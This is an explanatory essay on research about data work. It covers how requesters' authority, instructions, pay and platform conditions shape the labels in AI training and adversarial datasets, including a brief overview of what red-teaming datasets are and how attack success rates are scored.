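# How unequal resources and authority shape AI datasets: what research on data work has found

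## What are data work and adversarial datasets?

Data work is the human labour of collecting, selecting, cleaning, labelling, writing and checking the data that developers use to train or test AI systems. Most of these systems learn from examples, which people must first find, sort and label. The people who do these tasks are called data workers, and they usually work for an outsourcing company or through an online platform. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) reserves the term "data work" for outsourced collection, curation, classification, labelling and verification, but acknowledges that doctors, teachers and anyone who solves a website's reCAPTCHA test do some of the same work. An adversarial dataset is a product of data work that consists of inputs people chose or wrote to expose a model's failures.

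AI developers still need people, even as models improve. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, call human input indispensable for training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and evaluation. Companies are also paying more for it. Mercor, an American firm that recruits professionals to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The Information reported these figures from a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) summarised them in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

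### One comment, from collection to use

Suppose a company wants software that hides abusive comments on a video site. The company is the requester (some studies say "client"), meaning the company or research team that commissions data and writes the instructions. It begins by choosing which channels, languages and months to gather comments from. One of the comments it gathers is a sarcastic remark about somebody's accent.

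The requester next decides which labels that remark can receive. A label is the category or score attached to an item of data, here "offensive" or "not offensive". The instructions define both and give examples. If they offer no option for "depends who is speaking", nobody who handles the remark later can choose it.

The remark can then take one of two routes. One is an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which *Turkopticon* (Irani and Silberman, 2013) describes in detail. The requester builds a web form, writes the instructions, supplies the items and sets a price. The requester also restricts who may take the task by country, test results or approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted and paid for. A worker reads the remark, picks a label and submits it.

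Checking is largely automatic. The requester plants items whose answers it already knows, or sends the same item to several workers and discards answers that differ from the majority's. If four workers find the remark harmless and a fifth, who happens to have that accent, finds it insulting, the fifth answer is discarded. The requester may also refuse to pay for an answer, and under the terms that Irani and Silberman examined, it still kept the rights to the rejected work. They described one platform more than a decade ago, but Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, still identify management by algorithm as what distinguishes platforms from outsourcing firms.

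Requesters can also use an annotation company, which employs or contracts workers to label data for them. Human managers stand between the requester and the worker, so a worker who hesitates over the sarcastic remark can, at least in principle, ask somebody. Miceli and Posada found that many requesters preferred this arrangement even though it cost significantly more per item, because they expected better data from specialised firms they could talk to directly. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 major firms in this industry across 43 of Africa's 55 countries and found that most of the firms' business came from North America and Europe.

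Labels can still change after the labelled file is delivered. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) point out in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* that model developers clean the data further and sometimes relabel it, and for that reason they describe requesters as co-designers of the dataset. The remark may therefore end up with a label that no worker gave it.

The last role is the dataset user, who trains or tests a model on the file. This is often the requester again, but with a public dataset it may be someone else who has never seen the instructions. In training, the developer fits the model to many examples, including the remark and its label. In testing, the model labels the remark, and the tester compares its answer with the stored label, which is now treated as correct. A dataset is used as a benchmark when many groups test models on it under the same scoring rule to compare them.

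For chatbots, workers often write the item from scratch. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report published on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a former journalist's work on a Mercor project. Several hundred people there wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for what made the answer ideal. Other workers reviewed the results, and managers referred to the requester only as "the client". Unlike people who tick boxes on a platform, the writers were drafting part of the standard themselves. Some work of this kind is also very well paid, with recruiters now advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Findings about badly paid labellers may not apply to these workers.

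### Five ways of intervening in data

"Labelling" is too narrow a word for everything that happened to the remark. In 2019 Michael Muller and colleagues, who study human-computer interaction, interviewed 21 data science professionals and arranged what they did with data along a scale of intervention. It has five points, which the comment dataset can illustrate:

- **Discovery:** people treat data as given. The team takes the comments that the site already stores.
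- **Capture:** people decide what to record and how. The team saves the text of a comment but leaves out the video beneath which it stood.
- **Curation:** people select and clean. Spam goes, and perhaps so does every comment in a language that nobody on the team reads.
- **Design:** people shape the data to fit a purpose, for example by collapsing five grades of rudeness into a yes or a no.
- **Creation:** people make data that did not exist before, such as a label or a comment written for the purpose.

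Data at the low end of the scale is less neutral than it looks, since the comments that one team "discovers" were captured by an earlier team. In 2022, Muller and Angelika Strohmayer addressed this problem with the idea of a "forgettance stack". *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, Muller's own account of the research, explains that each step can put assumptions into the data, and the next step tends to hide them behind a belief that the operation was objective. A person looking at a finished spreadsheet of yeses and noes has no reason to think of the five grades.

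That account also describes requirements that clients imposed after a team had finished a full set of labels. The 2019 scale does not cover this, because it sorts interventions by kind and not by who is entitled to make them or to undo someone else's.

### Where the research came from

Such questions predate machine learning's need for labelled data. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that tried to reproduce a specialist's decisions using rules the builders had drawn out of the specialist. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did long fieldwork among these builders, argued in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that they used the word "work" very selectively, both about their own jobs and about those of the experts they studied. They did not write down what they did not count as work, so the encoded knowledge was incomplete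 and the systems failed in real situations. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) concludes more broadly from Forsythe's studies that the systems reflected the interests and perspectives of their builders, many of whom were white, middle-class Western men.

Later researchers replaced the single expert with a crowd. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) describe how the field came to dismiss careful annotation as slow and expensive, and turned to huge web collections and non-expert workers. People had been paid by the piece for data tasks before. Irani and Silberman mention a 1985 American court case about people who looked up telephone numbers at home for a fee per number; the courts ruled that they were employees entitled to the minimum wage. Amazon added a way for programmers to call on people from inside a program, and Jeff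 Bezos presented the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service".

Research on crowdwork developed around that arrangement, and some of it was openly partisan. Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension that workers used to review requesters. By 2013 workers had installed it more than 7,000 times, and it later became an organising project. Irani's *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing* quotes Sherry Stanley, the first worker to be the project's lead organiser, as saying that companies and universities hire people like her "to clean, organize, or make data".

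From about 2020, researchers in human-computer interaction began to ask how the hierarchy affects the data as well as the workers. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) drew on fieldwork at two annotation companies and applied the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that others accept as natural. Naturalisation happens when a chosen category comes to seem self-evident to those who use it. A year later, Miceli, Posada and Yang called on colleagues to "study up", a phrase from the anthropologist Laura Nader, by examining the people who commission datasets as well as those who label them.

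### Red teaming and the two senses of "adversarial"

Red teaming is testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful or unwanted output. The name comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer security specialists adopted the practice for simulated break-ins and AI developers followed. The study is based on 22 interviews with people who make or evaluate red-teaming datasets.

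Datasets that come out of red teaming are called "adversarial", but the word has a different meaning in research on tasks such as reading comprehension. There, an adversarial dataset consists of examples kept because a particular model, the target, gets them wrong. Researchers built these datasets because by the early 2020s models were scoring so high on existing benchmarks that little room remained to measure progress. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, name two common ways of making harder sets. A team can filter an existing dataset to remove the easy examples, or it can put a model in the loop, with annotators writing new examples while a live model answers and looking for ones it gets wrong. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading* (2022) calls this second method dynamic adversarial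 data collection.

An adversarial question-answering dataset has an answer key, so answers can be marked without a theory of values. If a passage says that a train left at noon and the model answers "midnight", the model is wrong. The weakness is in how the questions are selected. If the dataset keeps only questions that one target model got wrong, that model scores zero by construction, whatever its general ability, and a different model may find the same questions easy.

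Safety researchers usually use "adversarial dataset" to mean a set of prompts written to draw out harmful answers. These prompts have no answer key, so somebody has to draw up a harm taxonomy, the list of categories used to sort the prompts and answers, and somebody has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Often an automatic judge, a language model or classifier built for the purpose, makes that decision. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw an answer judged harmful. If the judge counts 30 of 200 answers as harmful, the rate is 15%. A stricter judge might count 50, which would make the rate 25% for the same model and prompts.

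Dataset makers define harm differently. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that AdvBench (2023) frames harm as a breach of the model's own safety constraints, while HarmBench (2024) uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A prompt can be adversarial in both senses if a team writes it to elicit harm and then keeps it because it worked on one model.

In 2024 MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, funded the Indian civic-technology group Tattle to produce 2,000 Hindi prompts for a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, who followed the project, report that 23 contributors wrote prompts for two of the categories. The consortium's role was roughly that of the requester in the comment example, and Tattle's was roughly that of the annotation company. The contributors did the data work, though Tattle gave them much more say than data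 workers usually have.

### The claim and its three parts

Data work researchers argue that money, authority and institutional standing largely determine what goes into a dataset and which values it reflects. These are separate influences, and a person can have one without the others. An attorney paid $400 an hour may have no say over a project's categories, and an unpaid volunteer may help define one.

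Resources are money, time and computing. Miceli and colleagues wrote in 2021 that decisions about data depend on "what is possible in terms of time and budgets". A requester who can pay ten people to label a sarcastic remark learns something about how people disagree over it, which a single label can't show. If resources shape data, a change in budget should change the labels even when the instructions and the workers stay the same. If it doesn't, low pay still wrongs workers, but it explains little about datasets.

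Authority is the standing to set a category or settle a dispute. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), small groups of researchers and AI practitioners still write most categories and instructions, and large numbers of other people apply them. Differences between labels may instead come from differences between labellers. This is hard to separate from the effect of authority, because a worker who obeys an instruction and one who agrees with it produce the same label. Much of this research relies on fieldwork and interviews, which can show a manager overruling a worker but are much less good at showing what share of labels this affects. The claim that unequal resources and authority largely shape datasets depends on that share.

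Institutional influence concerns whose datasets other people adopt. Paullada and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a few benchmarks had shaped some of the field's most significant developments. In 2026 Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reported that institutions in the Global North still create the overwhelming majority of AI datasets, including those for red teaming. Neither observation shows that prestige led people to adopt these datasets. A dataset can also spread because it is good, free, or the first available. Showing institutional influence would require cases in which people chose a dataset from a well-placed institution over an equal or better one from elsewhere.

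## Who decides what a label means?

Much of the argument about authority rests on the fieldwork for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. In the summer of 2019, Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at the two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They wanted to know who decides which category best describes a piece of data, and at what stage.

The Buenos Aires company employed around 200 data workers on fixed salaries, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. It divided them into four teams, each with a project manager and several team leaders. Some workers labelled images, and reviewers confirmed or corrected the labels. The Sofia company was much smaller. Three salaried employees ran ten projects with about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, who mostly worked remotely. The researchers also interviewed managers at larger annotation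 companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin computer vision company that commissions labelled images. They conducted 24 interviews in all.

Miceli and colleagues preferred these companies to online platforms because a clear hierarchy would let them trace a labelling decision back to a person. They also expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers, and companies that hire such workers were the most willing to give the researchers access. This is a sensible way to study how these tensions work, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers looked where they expected to find them.

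### Damaged cars, faces and a petrol station

The first project came to Sofia from a Spanish requester, who sent photographs of damaged cars, a PDF of step-by-step instructions and a purpose-built annotation tool. For each photograph, an annotator picked the damaged part from a list, such as a door or tyre, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. Eva (all names are code names), the company's founder, believed the requester was building an app for reporting damage to insurers, but she was vague about it. Ali, who chose the annotators, briefed them and checked their pictures every day, did not know what the labels were for and had not asked.

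When annotators' labels differed, Ali called them into the office to go through the pictures together. Eva explained that two careful people can interpret a scratch or a dent differently, so the company invested in "the standardization of everyone's understanding". An insurer needs a single definition of severe damage, but a driver might well want a different one, and annotators who don't know what the labels are for can't notice that conflict.

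The second project, also in Sofia, was more sensitive. A local company wanted labelled faces for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. The pictures included selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. Annotators were instructed in a short email to draw a box around each face and record a sex (male or female), an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The age bands overlapped, so a sixteen-year-old could go into either of two. The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, although about 98% of the annotation company's workers came from there.

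The researcher on site kept asking how anyone could judge characteristics such as age from a photograph. Ali found the question odd and zoomed in on the area around one person's eyes to show how he judged age. He insisted that everything was clear, and nobody on the team had come to him with a question. Eva considered the project controversial but doubted that her clients would spend time or money on the problem. Anna, an intern, suspected that requesters preferred an outsourcing company "that doesn't ask too many questions".

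The third project gave the workers more freedom. A large corporation in Argentina wanted to count and classify the vehicles driving into a petrol station. It gave the same trial job to several annotation companies, planning to sign a contract with the best, and supplied camera footage but no categories. At the Buenos Aires company, three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked on the first hour of video together. They began by counting everything, lost track, and agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then the annotators suggested adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, which the team leader and the analyst approved. The team had to decide such things as whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category.

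The team did not much like this freedom. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said the team wasn't used to such ambiguity. Nati, the quality analyst, described trying to guess what the client would value. Giving each annotator one category to count was faster but left nobody to check the counts, and Nati did not expect the client to pay for checking. Miceli and Posada, who drew on fieldwork at the same company, describe what appears to be the same job and add that the requester wanted labels in "neutral" Spanish. Workers and managers therefore argued over which names for vehicles the requester would find neutral.

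Miceli and colleagues take the petrol station case as evidence that a requester's authority can shape labels even when the requester gives no instructions. They may be right, but the workers were competing for a contract, and people in that position will try to please whoever awards it, whatever they believe about vehicles. An ordinary job with open categories would be a better test, but such jobs were rare. Miceli and Posada saw workers help build the categories in only one of the company's projects.

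### How a doubtful case moves upward

Elisabeth also explained what normally happens when an annotator can't decide on a label, such as whether an SUV belongs with the cars. The annotator asks the reviewer. A reviewer who can't settle it asks the team leader, who may pass it on to quality assurance, and from there it goes to a contact person at the requester's company. The requester has the final say, and Elisabeth assumed that it had its own hierarchy for such questions.

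She remembered an earlier project in which she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client told the team it was all wrong. She concluded that she had been mistaken. Perhaps she was, since the client knew what the product needed, but she may have read the images correctly and misjudged only what the client wanted. The finished label doesn't record the disagreement.

At both companies, Miceli and colleagues found that workers resolved doubts more often by asking a superior than by discussing them with one another. They don't report how many cases were escalated, or how far. Probably most labels never went further than a reviewer. In those cases, the requester's influence came earlier, through the list of options. For example, an annotator who labeled a face "Latino" without asking anyone was still choosing from seven options that someone else had sent by email.

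### Symbolic power and its limits

Miceli and colleagues drew four general observations from the projects. The first, which they call standardisation, is that briefings, guidelines and quality checks all pushed workers towards a single reading of the data. When the researchers asked people what "quality" meant, nearly everyone said it meant some version of doing what the client expects.

The researchers use "layering" to describe the hierarchy of people above the annotator. Every company they studied had at least reviewers and quality analysts. Some also had team leaders and project managers, and important requesters often hired outside consultants to evaluate the work. Pay and status rose with each layer, and people gave more weight to the judgement of those higher up. Having so many layers also made it hard to tell who was responsible for a label.

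Most annotators found the labels self-evident and rarely discussed them, which Miceli and colleagues call naturalisation. Their last observation, profit orientation, is that annotation companies competed on speed and uniformity, while requesters would not or could not pay for closer attention to ethics. The researchers report seeing no intention to do harm.

Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power connects these observations. He argued that people have very unequal authority to establish a classification, and that this authority tends to go with money, education and connections. It works best when people accept it as legitimate and don't notice that the categories are arbitrary, in the sense that someone with the discretion to choose picked them in line with their own interests and could have picked others.

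In data work, requesters want labels that serve their products, and they pay for the labour. The layers between requester and annotator pass the requester's categories down, and standardisation removes competing interpretations. Naturalisation then keeps objections rare. Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators accept the categories as correct and also accept that whoever pays has the right to set them. This second kind of acceptance explains why the workers in the petrol station case looked for the requester's opinion even though they had no categories to accept.

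One difficulty is that the theory fits almost any behaviour. Under the theory, an annotator who finds a label obvious has naturalised it, and one who dislikes a label but uses it has had it imposed. But some labels are obvious, and nobody needs a theory of power to explain why annotators agree that a picture of a dented car door shows a car door. The theory is much more relevant to the faces project, because people in different countries sort the same face differently. Researchers could test whether workers had come to accept a label or already agreed with it by asking them to label the same images before and after seeing the instructions. Miceli and colleagues didn't do this or compare labels made under different chains of command.

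Their evidence is also thinnest for the lowest-ranked workers. Everyone they interviewed in Buenos Aires was at least a reviewer or technical leader, and those interviews were in fluent Spanish. The interviewees who worked only as annotators were in Sofia. The founder there had proposed them, and most spoke low to medium English. The researchers report that some simplified their statements and often couldn't give detailed answers, and that another informant had to translate for two of them. To get round this, the researchers asked people to demonstrate the work on screen. Someone who said "It's easy" may well have come to see a category as natural, but may also have been limited by speaking a second language or guarded with a visitor the boss had let in.

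Workers at both companies also said that clear instructions, a simple tool and fewer categories made the job easier. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* acknowledges that the hierarchy guided workers as well as constraining them. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) likewise links clear rules, together with higher pay, to better performance. These findings suggest that removing the instructions would not be much of a remedy, though they don't show that the workers thought the categories were right.

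### What requesters put in their instructions

Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents for data tasks to see what requesters ask for, alongside 55 interviews and their own observations from 2019 to 2021. The documents came from three platforms operating in Venezuela and from the Buenos Aires company. The study reuses the Buenos Aires fieldwork and some of the same interviews, including Eva's, so it extends the earlier study more than it independently checks it.

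Many categories made sense only from the requester's point of view. "Foreign language" meant any language except English. The examples for "mail truck" were all United States Postal Service vehicles. In one task, workers had to sort faces as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous, and could choose "Ambiguous" only when they could not identify a race. Many of the Latin American workers told the researchers that this scheme made no sense to them.

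Other definitions followed from what the requester planned to sell. A social media company had workers judge whether a post was "building awareness", which it defined as giving information about a brand or product. A post about the author's own life that mentioned a restaurant in passing didn't qualify. This definition is usable for an advertising product, but the name would mislead anyone who saw the label without the instructions.

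Workers sometimes had no label for the answer they wanted to give. In a task that sorted faces into male and female, "other" meant that the box contained no face, so workers could not record that neither word fitted. Instructions for labelling street scenes covered pedestrians who were sitting down but not people lying on benches or on the ground, apparently because no one had considered that some people sleep outdoors. The requester later had to add a label for them. Requesters do revise their categories, then, but most of the platform workers had no way to suggest a revision.

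The clearest conflict over meaning came from a hate speech task. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, said the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but that a Latino would read it differently. If he followed his own reading, the requester would mark his work as wrong. This case is stronger evidence of imposed meaning than any number of cases where annotators found a label easy, because the two readings conflict and everyone involved knows the requester's will count.

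Requesters backed up their definitions with threats. One warned in its instructions that people who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Workers also usually had to choose from a fixed menu of options that they could not add to. Besides checking answers against known answers and the majority's choice, the platforms showed workers the same item again later and treated a changed answer as spam. A worker who changed an answer after thinking harder about a borderline case could therefore be penalized.

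Workers on the platforms often noticed that a category didn't fit but applied it anyway because they depended on the income, which complicates the account of naturalisation. Miceli and Posada argue that these workers had still naturalised the belief that the client is always right. But people who obey because they fear a ban have not accepted the requester's meaning as natural, so their behaviour is not an example of symbolic power in Bourdieu's sense. Economic pressure explains it well enough. The resulting label is the same whether workers accept a category or apply it under pressure, but the remedy is different. Encouraging workers to question categories might help annotators like those in Sofia, but it would do little for Gonzalo, who already questions them and has nobody to tell.

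Workers and their managers also had some influence over what labels meant. Venezuelan workers wrote guides for each other in Spanish that explained the categories and how to avoid being banned, though these mostly helped people work out what the requester meant. The Buenos Aires company's managers drafted instructions jointly with its most important client, but no one below team leader took part. One of the three platforms let workers comment on the outputs they were judging.

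### How requesters settle on the correct answer

Requesters seem less sure of themselves in interviews than in these studies, which mostly portray them as distant figures who know exactly what they want. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 52 American requesters, held between November 2022 and January 2023. Thirty-eight commissioned data for research and 14 for commercial products. Most used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many had learned from colleagues, search engines or YouTube how to commission work, and seven had learned by trying things out.

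Most requesters had only a vague idea of who did their tasks. Several pictured "the general public" but filtered workers heavily. One required an approval rating of 98% and another 99%, and the minimum number of completed tasks ranged from 50 for one requester to 1,000 for another. Some admitted only native English speakers, or used a worker's country as a stand-in for fluency. Requesters also rejected answers that arrived too fast. Rothschild and colleagues point out that someone who draws boxes around objects all day will be quicker than a requester who has drawn a few for practice, so this rule can shut out the most experienced workers.

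Some requesters wrote the correct answers themselves, which is the most direct use of their authority. Others treated the majority's answer as correct, unlike in Elisabeth's chain, where somebody higher up decides. Under majority rule, the workers collectively determine the answer within the requester's categories, and the requester decides only that a minority answer is a mistake. In practice, the workers' choices may not be very independent. Miceli and Posada found that many of the Venezuelan workers' groups circulated guides so that members would not stray from the majority.

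The requesters Rothschild and colleagues studied said little about the workers who produced their data unless they were unhappy with it. Then they talked about "bad actors" who cheated or clicked at random. Some workers surely do, but confusing instructions also produce data that looks bad, and a requester who blames the workers will not find the problem in the instructions.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they distinguish several reasons that labels vary or go wrong. An error means that the annotator didn't follow the instructions. Ambiguity means that the instructions don't contain enough information to decide the label, and impossibility means that the item itself lacks the necessary information. Labels can also vary because they depend on the annotator's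 values, or go wrong because the wrong kind of annotator produced them, as when an AI system answers a question about human preferences. Replacing the workers solves only some of these problems. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although this would not have fixed unclear instructions.

The interviews with requesters also have limits. Students on a methods course conducted most of them and found many of the participants through their own networks. Most participants were academics, all were in the United States, and they were describing their own conduct. A university researcher with a small labelling task is in a very different position from the company that sent the seven ethnicity categories to Sofia.

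### What newer fieldwork confirms and what it limits

Fieldwork in China closely matches the findings from 2019. In *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied people who label data and step in when AI systems fall short. The research ran from January 2023 to January 2024, and one researcher spent nine weeks as an intern in an annotation centre. Annotators' work there went to reviewers, then to quality inspectors, and then to inspection staff appointed by the client. A batch that failed at any stage could go back for more work. Clients typically demanded an accuracy rate above 95%. A worker called Zimo defined accuracy as meeting the client's requirements, much as people in Buenos Aires and Sofia had defined quality.

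Zhang and colleagues also noticed that workers sometimes deferred to a machine's output as the likely right answer, which earlier studies had not reported. This adds another authority to the chain. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account based on nine months of fieldwork and describes the hidden labour of reconciling ambiguous data with the client's accuracy target. The agreement with the 2019 findings is less independent than it looks, since Tianling Yang worked on both projects and Milagros Miceli joined the 2025 paper.

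When workers ask the requester what a label means, they are sometimes asking their own employer rather than an outside customer. According to Sixth Tone, an online magazine about China, the country's internet giants have moved sensitive labelling to inland centres that they own or tightly control, because they fear leaks.

Some language model developers have moved towards hiring data workers through intermediaries. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a 2024 statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that several data work platforms engage and manage the people who compare its models' answers and probe the models for weaknesses. Anthropic repeated this in 2025. For a 2022 paper, its researchers had hired workers themselves through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and reported that they did not filter workers by how much they agreed. So requesters don't always insist on uniformity.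 In these statements, Anthropic does not say who decides when two workers prefer different answers.

*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker, 2025) poses a more serious challenge to the 2020 argument by Miceli and colleagues that instructions from above subdue annotators' own judgement in most cases. The researchers interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled data about human identity, such as demographic categories and clothing. The workers' social position and experience influenced their decisions, with unintended results when the client's instructions had not addressed the matter. This suggests that workers still use a good deal of their own judgement where instructions leave gaps.

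The requester's authority and the annotator's background can both shape a single label. In the faces project, the requester supplied the seven ethnicities, but the email didn't explain where one ended and the next began. Two annotators who had grown up in different places could follow it faithfully and still sort the same face differently. The requester's authority would explain why "Caucasian" was on the list, and the annotator's background might explain which faces received it. How much of a finished dataset depends on each remains an open question, and it is central to the dispute over worker bias.

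### Would a different chain of command change the labels?

A less hierarchical team might produce equally standardised data. Harvey and colleagues' interviews with ten researchers in late 2025 come close to testing this, although they were not designed to. All ten had labelled data, and nine had also managed annotation projects. They were closer than the Sofia workers to the people who set the categories, yet they described a similar pressure to make labels uniform.

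One interviewee was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team chose to code each exchange as a whole, rather than sentence by sentence, because that would increase agreement between coders. As a result, three references to a woman's sexual behaviour within one exchange counted once. The interviewee knew that this lost information, because repeating a claim makes it affect listeners more. Three other interviewees believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single label for the next step. Most of those who managed projects calculated agreement between annotators and tried to get it high, even though they acknowledged that annotators can agree and be wrong. They felt that outsiders would not otherwise take the data seriously.

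A simpler explanation than power is that anyone who needs data they can count or use to train a model will be tempted to flatten disagreement, whoever is in charge. A defender of the power account could reply that academic reviewers are also an authority, and that these researchers were guessing what a journal would want much as Nati guessed what a client would want. That is partly fair, but it would make every shared standard a form of authority. In a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) describe a "consensus trap", in which the field treats human disagreement as technical noise. If the trap is that general, putting different people in charge would change which categories a dataset uses, but might do much less to change how it handles doubt.

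An experiment could separate these effects, but none of the fieldwork described here ran one. Researchers would give several teams the same images and starting instructions. A requester would settle doubtful cases in one team, a majority vote in another, and open discussion in a third. The differences between the teams' labels would measure how much the chain of command affects labeling.

Existing company records might offer a cheaper way to measure how clients' changes to their instructions affect labels. Miceli and colleagues complained in 2020 that nobody recorded who made labelling decisions or why. Miceli and Posada later found that the Buenos Aires company kept records of the changes clients requested, to protect itself if a client complained. If a company let researchers compare the labels from before and after each change, they could count how many labels the change altered.

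## How do pay and working conditions affect the data?

Gonzalo, a data worker, thought the definition in a hate speech task was wrong but followed it because the requester would otherwise have marked his work as wrong. Miceli and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is a general problem, because poor conditions make workers depend on the job and so less able to question their instructions, which affects the dataset.

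The argument is both that pay and working conditions are unjust and that they change the data. These claims need different evidence. For example, a company can cheat a worker out of a week's pay and still receive the same labels that a well-paid worker would have given.

### How a bad job could produce a bad label

Suppose a worker in Venezuela is labelling street scenes for a self-driving car company and sees a man asleep on a bench. The instructions cover pedestrians who are walking or sitting, and she can see that they don't cover him.

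The worker has few other ways to earn dollars, so she can't risk losing her account. The platform pays by the item, so time spent raising the problem is unpaid, and there is usually nobody to raise it with. If she picks an unexpected label, the automatic checks may count it as an error, and the platform bans people who make too many errors. So she picks "sitting" and moves on. Other workers in her position do the same, so their answers agree, the data passes the checks, and the requester may never notice the gap.

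This mechanism predicts obedience rather than carelessness. A worker who fears a ban may take great care to give the requester the expected answer. Most experiments on pay, however, measure whether better-paid people make fewer mistakes. A dataset could contain very few mistakes and still have no label for the man on the bench.

### What the work pays

In June 2019 the annotation company in Buenos Aires paid $1.70 an hour, Argentina's legal minimum. Miceli and colleagues report that this left workers far below the poverty line, in a year when prices rose by about 54%. Natalia, a project manager, told Miceli and Posada that the company preferred not to hire applicants who seemed able to find work elsewhere. The company meant to help people whom other employers turned away, but the policy also gave it workers who would find it hard to leave.

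The workers were mostly satisfied. They had salaried desk jobs, and several came from families that had only done informal work such as cleaning or construction. They had won their fixed salary and benefits by organising, and in 2019 they were negotiating to work from home and get better health cover. In Sofia, where the company paid freelancers per picture, most were content with the rate, but many wanted steadier work.

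The Venezuelan platform workers were in a much weaker position. When Miceli and Posada did that fieldwork online, between July 2020 and June 2021, workers earned $15 to $60 a week, averaging about $20. Workers put the national minimum wage at around $1 a month in March 2021. Platform work therefore paid badly by international standards but extremely well by local ones, so workers were very afraid of losing it. One worker, Olivia, who has diabetes, had no other income and paid for her own insulin.

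The platforms paid workers only once their balance reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost the money. Juan, a worker, said a platform banned him without explanation although his accuracy was high. He opened another account and worked for a week before the platform banned him again without paying him.

Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through workers' groups on social media, which may have drawn in people unusually committed to the work. But *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also reports heavy dependence on platform data work, which was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan workers in its study.

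More recently, Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scored 16 platforms for online work on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It found evidence at four of them that most workers earned at least their local minimum wage. The other 12 may not all underpay, because Fairwork withholds the point for minimum pay when it doesn't find enough evidence. Appen, for example, showed evidence of a minimum wage policy but could not receive the point because it had not met an earlier requirement on paying for all completed work.

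The four platforms that got the point (ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated) mainly sell freelance services or translation. Fairwork names Mechanical Turk, Appen and Clickworker as platforms traditionally known for data work, and none of these three got it. Mechanical Turk scored zero out of ten overall. The figure of four in 16 may therefore make data work look better than it is.

Fairwork also surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. About 31% had gone unpaid at least once, and only 35% felt secure about their platform earnings all or most of the time. Forty per cent did not know about appeal processes. Fairwork did not design the survey to be representative, and it included translators and other freelancers as well as data workers.

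Alejandra, a social science graduate in Peru who worked for Appen, was one of the data workers Fairwork interviewed. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 in a six-to-nine-hour day, but some days she made only $1 or $3. Training and qualification tests were unpaid. In September 2024 she lost access to her account on a client's platform, although her quality scores were between 90% and 95%. Months later, she still had no explanation.

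### A divided market in 2026

Recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour for data work. These lawyers are in the same industry as Alejandra but hardly in the same labour market, so an average wage for data workers would be a poor guide to what either earns. Expert work has not replaced the older kind of data work. In 2026, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues still described labour exploitation as entrenched in dataset production.

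Well-paid contractors may still depend on one company for their next project, and may know as little about the requester as the Mercor writers whose managers called it only "the client". But a contractor who is also a practising lawyer can usually afford to lose the work. If dependence keeps workers quiet, such contractors should object to bad instructions more often than workers who need the income, which would be worth testing.

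Legal protection has improved in some places. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work covers online workers as well as drivers and couriers, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Fairwork points out that most other efforts to regulate platforms have concerned work done in a particular place, such as deliveries.

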